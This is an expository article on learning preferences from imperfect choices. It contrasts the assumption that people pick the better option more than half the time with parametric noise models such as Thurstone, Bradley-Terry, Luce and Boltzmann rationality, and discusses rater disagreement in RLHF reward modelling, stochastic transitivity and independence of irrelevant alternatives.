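# Learning preferences from imperfect choices: assuming only better-than-even accuracy versus assuming a model of the noise

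## Inferring preferences from choices that contain mistakes

Preference inference means working out what people value from what they choose. Economists use it to study consumers and investors, psychologists to study judgement, and AI developers to train systems on what people want. But people sometimes choose an option they do not prefer, as when a shopper grabs the wrong jar or a reviewer skims two reports and recommends the weaker one. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell which ones are mistakes, so any conclusion about preferences depends on an assumption about the mistakes. Some methods assume only that people pick the better of two options more often than not. Others assume a specific formula for how the chance of a mistake depends on how much better one option is than the other.

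### Preference, utility and choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a person's subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another. Theorists usually add two conditions, completeness and transitivity. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. A person who meets both conditions has a preference order, a ranking from best to worst that may contain ties. Real people do not always meet them. For example, someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

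Utility is a number for how much a person values an option. AI researchers call such a number a reward when a system learns or maximises it. Economists once took utility to measure pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should use only the order in which people rank their options. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define a person's preference as whatever the person chooses, which makes mistaken choices impossible. Most economists did not go that far. Anyone who talks about mistaken choices also has to reject Samuelson's definition, since a mistake is a choice that departs from a preference the person has independently of that choice.

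### Why one person gives different answers

The clearest sign that people choose imperfectly is that they contradict themselves. Mosteller and Nogee (1951) and Tversky (1969) offered people the same choice between gambles several times, with long gaps in between, and the answers varied. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reports that almost every participant in the many experiments since then has switched at least once. Researchers therefore describe behaviour using the probability that a person picks a given option from a given set, called a choice probability.

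Only some of this switching is error. Tastes change, and a person who wants coffee in the morning and refuses it in the evening has chosen correctly both times. Attention also lapses. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched a collection of chatbot ratings for cases in which one person had scored the identical exchange more than once. One rater gave an answer that merely repeated the user's prompt 47 points one time and 1 another, and the paper attributes the 47 to careless reading. People can also attend to both options and still misjudge them, as they do when comparing two lines of nearly equal length. Sometimes people have no settled preference. Another rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help.

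Agranov and Ortoleva add that some people vary their choices because they want to, not because of error or a change of taste. In their 2017 experiment, participants knew they were answering the same question several times in a row. Even so, 71% varied their answers, and 29% chose to pay for a coin flip to decide for them.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, accept that some people randomise on purpose but dispute that this explains ordinary inconsistency. They point out that the gambles in the 2017 study were either nearly equal in value or very unequal, which made it hard to detect a gradual effect of value differences. They ran a new experiment with 37 pairs, most with intermediate differences in value, and found that people chose less consistently the closer they were to indifference. How often participants asked for randomisation also didn't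 match how often they switched choices. In a further experiment, where a coin flip cost money, participants took it only 4.5% of the time.

If people switch between options more often when they are nearly indifferent, then how often they switch is evidence of how strongly they prefer one option. If they mix on purpose, a 70:30 split may be exactly what they want. For ordinary repeated choices, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues have the better evidence in this dispute, though all of it comes from gambles for money.

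### Seventy choices out of a hundred

Suppose a person faces the same two options, A and B, on 100 occasions and picks A 70 times. Several explanations fit this record. The person may prefer A and have picked B by mistake 30 times, or prefer B and have picked A by mistake 70 times, perhaps because a misleading label makes A look better. The person may also be indifferent and tend to take whatever is on the left, or have a taste that alternates between the two. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) notes that complete indifference "rationalizes any observed behavior". To learn anything about the person's preference from these choices, an experimenter has to rule out some of these explanations in advance.

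Bounded accuracy is the assumption that, of two options, a person picks the preferred one with probability above one half. It places no other restriction on the errors, so the person may be right 51% of the time on one pair and 99% on another, for reasons unrelated to utility. Chambers and colleagues build their statistical method on this assumption, and experimenters can use it without knowing the error probabilities. Under bounded accuracy, the 70 choices rule out a preference for B, apart from the small risk that the sample is a fluke. They don't show how much better A is, and strictly they don't rule out indifference either, because Chambers and colleagues assume nothing about how an indifferent person chooses.

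A parametric noisy-choice model is a formula with a few parameters that gives the probability of each choice from the options' utilities. In the usual formulas, people err often when two utilities are close and rarely when they are far apart. The Bradley-Terry model covers choices between two options. Boltzmann rationality covers any number of options and has a parameter, beta, for how reliably the person picks the better ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, picking A over B 70% of the time corresponds to a utility difference of about 0.85. If the same person picks C over D 90% of the time, the difference between C and D is about 2.2, so the analyst can conclude that C beats D by roughly 2.6 times as much as A beats B. Bounded accuracy doesn't allow this comparison, because C and D might just be easier to tell apart.

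The factor of 2.6 is cardinal information because it is the size of one difference relative to another. Ordinal information is only the direction of each difference, A over B and C over D.

Statisticians distinguish three ways in which an inference of either kind can fall short. The first is lack of identification, which means that even unlimited data of the given kind would not determine the quantity. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) applies essentially this definition to rewards. The overall level of utility in the Bradley-Terry model is not identified, because adding 10 to every utility changes no choice probability. The second is estimation error, which comes from having limited data and is the only one of the three problems that a larger sample reduces. After 70 choices of A in 100, for example, the true choice probability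 could plausibly lie between about 60% and 80%. The third is misspecification, where the assumed model of choice does not contain the true one. If the person picked A because it was on the left, an analyst who fits the Bradley-Terry model will still estimate a utility difference of 0.85 and mistake the habit of choosing the left option for a preference for A.

### Where the question arises

Experimental economists and psychologists face this problem whenever they ask people to choose between lotteries, or between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Political scientists face it when they study legislators' votes on competing bills. Some economists, following work by Sydney Afriat from 1967, look for a preference that fits every observed choice exactly, which does not allow for mistakes. Applied researchers more often add a random disturbance to each option's utility and assume that the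 person picks the option with the higher total. AI researchers have adopted the same approach, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as a popular class of models in which each option has a hidden utility that the person perceives imperfectly.

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward and the system learns behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. A robot might record how a person drives and search for a reward under which that driving makes sense. People drive imperfectly, so the search needs a model of their mistakes. Researchers soon adopted Boltzmann rationality as that model, first for demonstrations and later for comparisons, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes.

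Researchers disagree about how well a single rationality parameter, beta, can account for people's mistakes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that a fixed beta treats every mistake as uniform noise, when some are systematic biases. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that noisy rationality cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level*, however, reports that a Boltzmann model approximates many known biases well enough to improve the inferred reward, provided researchers learn beta from data.

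### Language models and their human raters

The largest current use of preference inference is in training language models, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters read a prompt with two candidate answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a well-calibrated score. They then train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the ones raters preferred tend to score higher. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that earn high scores. Developers usually fit the reward model using the Bradley-Terry model, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, observe that standard practice assumes the data follow it. According to Ghafouri and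 colleagues, the procedure also assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling raters who disagree recovers the truth.

Raters often disagree. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts to compare pieces of work from their own occupation without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, raters agreed on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person judged. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons between language-model answers, and found that the two experts assigned to a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. They could also declare a tie, so in many of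 those disagreements the two experts did not prefer opposite answers.

We cannot tell from these agreement figures alone how often raters err, or even whether they are right more often than wrong. Suppose all raters prefer the same answer, and each independently picks it with probability 0.8. Two of them will agree 68% of the time, because both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%. Two raters drawn at random will also agree 68% of the time if raters never err but 80% of them like short answers and 20% like long ones. The rate is again 68% if all raters share a preference but each independently picks the worse answer with probability 0.8.

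Asking the same person again helps to separate these cases, because people with firm but different tastes repeat their choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes such a test, on chatbot answers that did or did not draw on what the system remembered about the user. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of their own comparisons again. They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of cases, rising to 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and falling to 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With only ten people these figures are rough, but they show that a fair part of the disagreement in such data lies within each rater. Rater error could also explain one of Jha's findings. In MultiPref two experts and two crowdworkers judged every pair, and on the 2,885 pairs where each duo was unanimous, the duos named opposite winners 9.2% of the time.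 Four raters with one shared preference, each erring independently one time in five, would produce about 11% on such pairs by chance, so the result doesn't prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things.

Examining individual disagreements gives better evidence of real differences in taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset. They then sorted a sample of these disagreements by cause. Over 75% involved factors such as the length or complexity of an answer, or a prompt that left open what the user wanted. Errors in the answers, such as invented facts, contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. These shares are approximate because the researchers assigned the causes themselves and often found several in one case.

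In one of their examples, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift and gets two replies, one of 356 words and one of 53. A rater who prefers the short reply has made no mistake. If 30% of raters prefer the short reply and the rest prefer the long one, the long reply wins about 70% of the time even though no one makes an error. The 70% is then the share of raters who prefer the long reply, and it doesn't measure how reliably any one of them chooses.

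## The assumption that people are right more often than wrong

If q(x,y) is the probability that a person picks x when offered x and y, then bounded accuracy means that q(x,y) is greater than 1/2 whenever the person strictly prefers x to y. The amount by which it exceeds 1/2 may differ from pair to pair. Chambers and colleagues don't require preferences to be transitive. A later paper, *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023), adds a rule for ties, under which an indifferent person picks each option half the time. With that rule, 70 choices of A in 100 count against indifference as well as against a preference for B.

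The condition must hold for each pair separately. A shopper who picks the better jar 95% of the time on nine pairs and 40% of the time on a tenth is right nearly 90% of the time overall, but violates bounded accuracy on the tenth pair.

### Four versions

The weakest version of this assumption sets no minimum for the margin by which the probability of a correct choice exceeds 1/2. When the margin is small, identifying the better option in a pair takes many choices. If errors are independent and the person is right 70% of the time, the majority of 15 choices favours the better option about 95% of the time. At 51% accuracy, the same reliability requires roughly 6,800 choices.

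*Recovering Utility* uses a stricter version, in which accuracy on every pair stays above a fixed level greater than 1/2. Machine-learning researchers call this Massart noise. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) credits it to Massart and Nédélec (2006) and defines it as a minimum distance from even odds. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) defines it by the chance of a wrong label, which may vary from case to case in an unknown way but never exceeds some number η below 1/2. If η is 0.4, the person picks the preferred option at least 60% of the time. Both definitions come from the theory of classification, where a learner assigns one of two labels to each case. They apply to preference inference if each pair is treated as a case and the person's choice as its label.

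A third version, which statisticians call Tsybakov's margin condition, allows some pairs to be nearly even but limits how common they are. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applies it to comparisons between a prompt's best answer and some other answer. The share of prompts for which the best answer's chance of winning exceeds 1/2 by no more than t must be at most c × t^(α/(1−α)), where c is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α means clearer preferences. With c = 2 and α = 1/2, for example, the best answer may have a winning chance between 50% and 55% on at most 10% of prompts. With c = 4 and α = 2/3, the limit is 1%.

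Chambers and colleagues assume no minimum margin, but they do assume that a randomly drawn pair has zero probability of leaving the person indifferent, so the share of pairs within t of even odds shrinks to zero as t does. Tsybakov's condition also requires this share to shrink at a minimum speed. The speed depends on the experimenter as well as the person, since deliberately asking about close pairs makes the condition harder to meet.

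Luo and colleagues use the condition to bound how much reward a system loses by acting on an imperfect estimate. If the squared error of the estimate falls by a factor of 1,000, their bound on the loss falls by a factor of 10 without the condition and by a factor of about 32 when the condition holds with α = 1/2. The condition helps because a small error in the estimate changes which answer looks best only when two answers are close.

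The strictest version assumes the same error rate for every pair. Economists call this the tremble model because it treats errors like slips of the hand. Someone with a 10% error rate picks $20 over $10 nine times in ten, and $20 over $19.99 just as often. The person's ranking and the error rate together determine the choice probability for every pair without ties, so the tremble model is a parametric noisy-choice model as well as a special case of bounded accuracy. It describes choices between gambles poorly, because people are less consistent when the gambles are closer in value.

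### The same assumption in terms of noise

In the models that add a random error to utility, the person perceives a noisy difference of u(x) − u(y) + e on each occasion, where u is utility and e is the error. The person picks x if this noisy difference is positive. Leaving aside distributions with a gap or a lump at zero, the person picks x more than half the time exactly when the median noisy difference is positive. Bounded accuracy is therefore equivalent to assuming that the median noisy difference has the same sign as the true difference.

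Charles Manski's model of choice between two options, from 1975 and 1985, satisfies this assumption by giving the error a median of zero for every pair. Rosen and Ura (2024), in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand*, point out that the rest of the error's distribution may change with the options. Someone looking for a home might misjudge the difference in value between two similar flats by a few pounds a month, but between a flat and a house by hundreds. Even an analyst who knew all the utilities could not work out how often this person would choose correctly.

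Bounded accuracy requires slightly less than a median of exactly zero. Suppose a person favours whichever option is on the left by the equivalent of 0.5 units of utility. The person still usually picks the option on the right if it is better by 2 units, but usually wrongly picks the one on the left if the difference is only 0.3. Any such constant bias violates bounded accuracy when the options are close enough in utility. Experimenters can cancel this one by putting each option on the left half the time, provided the rest of the error is symmetric.

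Bounded accuracy is thus still an assumption about the noise, even though it involves no formula. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that an analyst who assumes only that errors average zero can learn nothing from choices about which of two options has the higher utility, even if the analyst knows the exact choice probabilities. This is because the average of a skewed distribution can have the opposite sign from its median. Suppose y is better than x by 0.2, but the person perceives x as better by 1 on 60% of occasions and y as better by 2 on the other 40%. The errors average zero, yet the person picks the worse option 60% of the time.

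Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between receiving 1 for certain and a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing. The person values an amount m at m^α, where α measures appetite for risk and varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one occasion to the next. The person takes the lottery whenever α exceeds 1, which happens 40% of the time. But the lottery's utility exceeds that of the sure payment by about 0.05 on average, because the person likes the lottery a great deal when α is high, although the median difference is about −0.26. An analyst who relies on bounded accuracy will conclude that the person prefers the sure payment. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count this conclusion as a mistake because they define the true preference as the option with the higher average utility.

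This example is less damaging than it looks, because the average depends on the units. With the formula m^α, a payment of 1 always has a utility of 1. If we instead rescale utility on each occasion so that a payment of 20 always has a utility of 1, the person makes the same choices, but the average difference becomes about −0.05, which now favours the sure payment. The median is negative on both scales. When a person's tastes really fluctuate, it is unclear how to compare the strength of Monday's taste with Tuesday's. The majority of choices then seems a better guide than an average that changes sign with the units. The objection is stronger when the person has one stable utility and misperceives it, because the size of each error then has a definite meaning.

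If the errors are symmetric around zero, the mean and median agree and the problem does not arise. The Bradley-Terry model has symmetric errors, so anyone who accepts it also accepts bounded accuracy. Response times can sometimes show whether skewed errors have led the analyst to a wrong conclusion.

### Near-ties

A fixed minimum margin is hard to defend when options vary continuously. Suppose someone compares a job at a fixed salary with another whose salary rises a penny at a time. With a minimum margin of 0.1, the person must pick the second job at most 40% of the time while it is worse and at least 60% of the time once it is better, so a raise of a penny or two would have to increase the choice probability by at least 20 percentage points.

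In experiments, accuracy rises gradually as the difference between two options grows. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this "perhaps one of the most robust facts in all of psychology". It holds when people judge which of two lights is brighter and when they say which of two colours they like more. Accuracy also rises gradually in the Bradley-Terry model, so it has no minimum margin above 50% unless the utilities must differ by some minimum amount. A utility difference of 0.04 gives an accuracy of 51%, and smaller differences give less.

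A fixed margin is more reasonable for a short list of clearly different options. Any finite list without ties has a smallest margin, although the analyst won't know what it is.

If a person errs only because the utilities of two options are close, near-ties don't matter, because choosing the worse option does the person little harm. But a comparison can also be difficult for other reasons. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives the example of health insurance plans that differ in monthly cost, provider network and covered services. Someone might pick the better plan only 51% of the time even though it is much better. Bounded accuracy allows for this, so an analyst who relies on it can't infer from a 51:49 split that a mistake would do little harm.

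### Making the same mistake again

Suppose a shopper has a 30% chance of misreading a label the first time and relies on that reading ever after. Before the shopper reads the label, each choice has a 70% chance of being correct. But the shopper then chooses the same way every time, so a hundred choices are no more informative than one, and there is a 30% chance that all hundred are wrong. If the errors were independent, with the same 70% accuracy, the chance that most of the hundred choices were wrong would be less than 1 in 10,000.

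Even a moderate tendency to repeat earlier answers makes asking a question again less useful. If any two answers to the same question have correlation r, n answers estimate the choice probability about as precisely as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.2, a hundred answers give about the same precision as five independent ones.

Bounded accuracy restricts the probability of each choice but not how errors on different occasions are related. Rosen and Ura therefore separately assume that errors are independent. Chambers and colleagues avoid the issue by drawing options at random so that the same pair almost never comes up twice. They note that a model with repeated questions would have to specify whether the person's answers stay constant or vary independently.

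Asking about new pairs helps only if errors on different pairs are unrelated. A shopper who has mistaken a sweetened jam for a sugar-free one may misjudge every pair that includes it.

The 70% accuracy is an average over shoppers drawn at random and asked once each. A shopper who has already misread the label has no chance of choosing correctly on that pair, so bounded accuracy is false for that shopper. An analyst can use the 70% to learn what shoppers who share a preference want, as long as they misread labels independently, but it does not justify trusting any one shopper's repeated choices.

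### More than two options

With two options, picking the better one more than half the time is the same as picking it more often than the other. With more options, a chooser can pick the best one more often than any other and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose a Boltzmann chooser with beta equal to 1 has ten options, one with a utility of 1 and nine with a utility of 0. It picks the best option with probability e/(e + 9), or about 23%, and each of the others about 8.5% of the time, so it makes a mistake 77% of the time.

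Given a choice between the best option and any one of the others, the same chooser picks the best about 73% of the time. This person satisfies bounded accuracy on every pair with a strict preference, and would fail only if we required the best of ten options to win more than half of all choices, which would happen only if beta exceeded ln 9, or about 2.2. Bounded accuracy extends more naturally to larger sets if we require only that the best option be chosen most often.

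It is, however, a separate assumption. Suppose a commuter prefers the bus to the train and takes it 60% of the time when there is one bus. The city then adds two more buses that are just as good. If the commuter still takes the train 40% of the time and divides the other trips equally, each bus gets 20%. The train is now the most frequent choice, although the commuter prefers every bus to it and picks the bus 60% of the time when choosing between the train and any one bus. This can't happen in the Boltzmann model, because adding options never changes the ratio between the probabilities of two existing ones. Bounded accuracy doesn't restrict how choices from pairs relate to choices from larger sets in this way.

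### Stochastic transitivity

If a person's preferences are transitive, bounded accuracy on each pair also means that the choice probabilities of different pairs constrain each other. Suppose there are no ties, and the person picks x over y and y over z more than half the time. Bounded accuracy then implies that the person prefers x to y and y to z. By transitivity the person also prefers x to z, and so picks x over z more than half the time.

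Psychologists call this pattern weak stochastic transitivity, and they also study two stronger conditions. All three apply when q(x,y) and q(y,z) are both at least 1/2. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) gives the model of choice equivalent to each condition.

| Condition | What it requires of q(x,z) | If q(x,y) = 0.6 and q(y,z) = 0.8 | Equivalent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least 1/2 | At least 0.5 | Choice depends on the utility difference divided by the pair's difficulty, which can be any positive number |
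| Moderate | Above the smaller of the other two, or all three equal | Above 0.6 | The same, but difficulties behave like distances: x against z is no harder than x against y and y against z added together |
| Strong | At least the larger of the other two, and above it if both exceed 1/2 | Above 0.8 | Choice depends only on the two utilities |

Bounded accuracy with transitive preferences implies only the weak condition. The Bradley-Terry model implies all three.

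An old example shows why the strong condition might fail. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony, and is then offered a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child would certainly take the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, but still hesitates between that bicycle and the pony. Under the strong condition, the child would have to be certain to pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony.

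Tversky and Russo (1969) found this pattern when they asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. As He and Natenzon report, the inmates correctly picked a slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when its shape was different, although the difference in area was the same. Bounded accuracy holds in both cases, but no model in which accuracy depends only on the two areas can produce both figures.

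Group averages like these need care, because differences between people can produce the same pattern. Si discusses an experiment on snacks in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. The strong condition would require the last figure to exceed 84%. Yet a population in which nobody ever makes a mistake could produce exactly these numbers:

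- 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then Fruit Snacks.
- 23% rank Fruit Snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's.
- 16% rank Fruit Snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat.
- 3% rank KitKat first, then Fruit Snacks, then M&M's.

Differences in taste can't explain the rectangles, since each question had a right answer, but the inmates may have misjudged shapes in different ways.

A lottery experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), which He and Natenzon also describe, gives better evidence against the strong condition. The researchers adjusted a risky and a safer lottery until each of 21 students was roughly indifferent between them, then offered a third lottery that was plainly better than the safer one. Students picked the third lottery 95% of the time against the safer lottery but only 78% of the time against the risky one. If every student had satisfied the strong condition, they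 would have picked it at least as often against the risky lottery as against the safer one, apart from sampling error and imperfect adjustment. The moderate condition holds in this experiment. A review by Mellers and colleagues (1992) found that people often satisfy the weak and moderate conditions but frequently violate the strong one.

If indifferent people choose each option half the time, then weak stochastic transitivity is the only restriction that bounded accuracy and transitive preferences place on choices between pairs. When a person's choice probabilities satisfy it, an analyst can rank the options by which one the person chooses more often in each pair, and the person will then appear to choose correctly more often than not. A clear violation by one person would show that at least one of these assumptions is false. Satisfying the restriction doesn't show that they are all true,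 because someone who picks the worse option 70% of the time on every pair also satisfies it, and the analyst would infer their ranking in reverse. If preferences needn't be transitive, bounded accuracy is consistent with any pairwise choice probabilities over a finite set of options.

The test is also fragile near ties. Si notes that a person can satisfy the weak condition while picking x over y 49% of the time, x over z 49% of the time and y over z 70% of the time. If both 49s become 50, the condition fails, because the person is then indifferent between x and each of the other two options but prefers y to z. The condition would still hold at 49.99%, which no realistic sample could distinguish from 50%.

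The weak condition rules out so little that it is not much use for prediction. Under it, someone who picks x over y 95% of the time, and y over z 95% of the time, may pick x over z only 51% of the time. He and Natenzon compare the weak and moderate conditions by counting how many rankings of the choice probabilities, from highest to lowest, each permits for a given order of the options. The moderate condition permits two thirds of the rankings that the weak condition permits when there are three options, and fewer than one in 17 when there are five. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) similarly finds that, in the setting it studies, the strong condition makes it possible to estimate all the choice probabilities accurately from noisy comparisons, but neither the moderate nor the weak condition permits meaningful estimation.

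## Models that give a formula for the noise

To predict how often a person will pick x over z, not just which one they prefer, an analyst has to specify how the person's errors behave. Four well-known models give a formula for this. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the oldest in 1927. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published theirs in 1952, and the psychologist Duncan Luce published his in 1959. AI researchers now mostly use the fourth, Boltzmann rationality. The last three give the same probabilities when there are only two options.

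### From Thurstone to Boltzmann

In Thurstone's model, a person perceives each option's utility with an independent, normally distributed error and picks whichever option seems better at that moment. The probability of picking x over y is then Φ((u(x) − u(y))/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that the formula fits equally well when the choices come from many people who never err but have different utilities, with each person choosing once.

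Bradley and Terry gave each option a positive strength π and set the probability of picking x over y at π(x)/(π(x) + π(y)). An option with a strength of 3 is therefore picked over one with a strength of 1 three times in four. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula back to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players. If π(x) is written as e^(u(x)), the probability becomes 1/(1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))), the logistic function of u(x) − u(y).

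Luce started from a condition on choices and did not mention noise. His choice axiom requires that when a menu shrinks, the remaining options keep their relative shares. A diner who orders soup 20% of the time and salad 10% of the time from a full menu must order soup two times in three when only those two are left. Luce proved that choices meet this condition exactly when each option x has a strength π(x) and the person picks x with probability π(x) divided by the sum of the strengths of all the options on offer.

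Boltzmann rationality is Luce's rule with each strength written as e^(βu), so the probability of picking x is e^(βu(x)) divided by the sum of e^(βu) over all the options. Knox and colleagues leave β out of most of their work because doubling β has the same effect on choices as doubling every utility. The value of β has meaning on its own only if the scale of utility is fixed in some other way, for example by measuring utility in pounds.

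### Deriving the logistic curve from noise

Luce's rule also follows from a model like Thurstone's but with errors drawn from a Gumbel distribution, where an error falls below t with probability exp(−e^−t). In this model, a person perceives A as u(A) plus one error and B as u(B) plus another, independent error, and picks whichever seems better. Let a = e^u(A) and b = e^u(B).

1. B's perceived utility falls below t with probability exp(−e^−(t − u(B))), which simplifies to exp(−b·e^−t).
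2. A's perceived utility falls below t with probability exp(−a·e^−t). Differentiating this gives the density of A's perceived utility at t, which is a·e^−t·exp(−a·e^−t).
3. A wins at the value t if A's perceived utility is t and B's is lower. Multiplying the two expressions gives a·e^−t·exp(−(a + b)·e^−t).
4. The total probability that A wins is the integral of this over all t. Substituting s for e^−t turns it into the integral of a·exp(−(a + b)s) from zero to infinity, which equals a/(a + b).

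Since a and b are the exponentials of the utilities, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. With a third option C, step 3 gains a factor of exp(−c·e^−t), and the result is a/(a + b + c). The same steps work for any number of options and give Luce's rule. Dividing the errors by beta gives the Boltzmann version, so a large beta means small errors.

Train (2009), in *Logit*, credits this result to Anthony Marley and its converse to McFadden. The converse is that independent and identically distributed errors must be Gumbel if choices follow Luce's rule.

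Hamilton and colleagues describe a psychological explanation for each distribution from Thompson and Singh (1967), who supposed that many small stimuli make up each sensation. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, the error is approximately normal and Thurstone's model follows. If it is the strongest of them, the error is approximately Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus. Neither explanation seems to fit how people judge a job offer or an essay. The logistic formula probably spread more because it was convenient, since normal errors give no simple expression for the choice probabilities when there are more than two options. In 1976 McFadden considered normal errors impractical for more than four options.

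One can argue for the formula without claiming anything about psychology. Suppose an analyst knows only how many comparisons each option has won and which options were compared with each other. Among all the sets of probabilities that would reproduce those totals on average, the one given by the Bradley-Terry model has the highest entropy, which roughly means that it adds the fewest assumptions. This is a good reason to use the model when nothing else is known, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way. Hamilton and colleagues note that Luce himself doubted whether entropy was relevant to choice.

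The choice between a normal and a logistic curve makes little difference for most purposes. If we scale both so that some utility difference gives 70% accuracy, twice that difference gives 84.5% on the logistic curve and 85.3% on the normal one. The curves differ more at five times the original difference, where the error rate is 1.4% on the logistic curve and 0.4% on the normal one. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar, but *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) shows that the choice of error distribution can significantly affect how accurately the parameters can be estimated from the data.

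### Adding up log-odds

In 1983, Thomas Jech proposed a way to estimate how often A would beat C without comparing them directly. Suppose a person picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If A beats B and B beats C, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, the method counts a win for A over C. If both comparisons go the other way, which happens 9% of the time, it counts a win for C. It ignores the other cases, so A wins 49 of every 58 that count, or 84.5%.

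This is also what the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a direct choice between A and C. The odds of A over B and of B over C are both 7 to 3, and the model multiplies them to get odds of 49 to 9 for A over C. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each step adds about 0.85, for a total of about 1.69. Jech called this the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". In the snack experiment that Si discusses, the model would predict 88% for KitKat over Fruit Snacks, but the observed figure was 61%.

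The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1955 that if the log-odds add along every chain of options, there are utilities for which the Bradley-Terry formula gives every pairwise probability. An experimenter can therefore test the formula without knowing any utilities, by asking many times about each pair among three options and checking whether the log-odds add.

The model also requires that accuracy depend only on the difference in utility. Let A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The table gives the probability of a correct choice for Boltzmann choosers with three values of beta, and for a chooser with the same error rate on every pair.

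| Pair | Utility difference | Beta = 0.5 | Beta = 1 | Beta = 3 | Constant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 62% | 73% | 95% | 73% |
| B or C | 1 | 62% | 73% | 95% | 73% |
| A or C | 2 | 73% | 88% | 99.8% | 73% |

The constant-error chooser has the same ranking as the others and also satisfies bounded accuracy. An analyst could distinguish this person from a Boltzmann chooser with beta equal to 1 only by asking about A and C, because the two are equally accurate on neighbouring options. If each pair came up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model for the constant-error chooser would predict about 66% for each neighbouring pair and 80% for A and C, which is wrong for every pair.

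Given all three options, the Boltzmann chooser with beta equal to 1 picks A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. Koyejo, in *Human Preference Models*, describes the usual extension to full rankings, in which the person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. This chooser would rank all three options correctly about 49% of the time (0.67 × 0.73).

Choice data can also fit the formula for reasons unrelated to human judgement. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if one source supplies all the winning answers and another independently supplies all the losing ones, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Suppose 60% of the winners and 20% of the losers use bullet points. Among pairs where only one answer has bullet points, that answer wins with odds of 0.6 × 0.8 to 0.4 × 0.2, or 6 to 1. The fitted utilities then describe how the two sources differ, whether or not anyone read the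 answers.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's rule implies that adding an option never changes the relative odds of two others. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected that it gives too large a share to options that people see as similar. The standard illustration is now a commuter who travels by car half the time and by red bus the other half. The bus company then paints some of its buses blue. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so the odds between the red and blue buses are even, and under Luce's rule the odds between the car and the red bus must stay even too. Each option therefore gets a third, and the car's share falls from a half to a third even though only the paint has changed. With nine colours of bus, the car's share would be 10%.

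The rule goes wrong here because the model's errors are independent. Each colour of bus gets its own error, so travelling by bus has two chances to look better than the car. In reality, a commuter who feels like taking the bus on a given morning would be happy with either colour.

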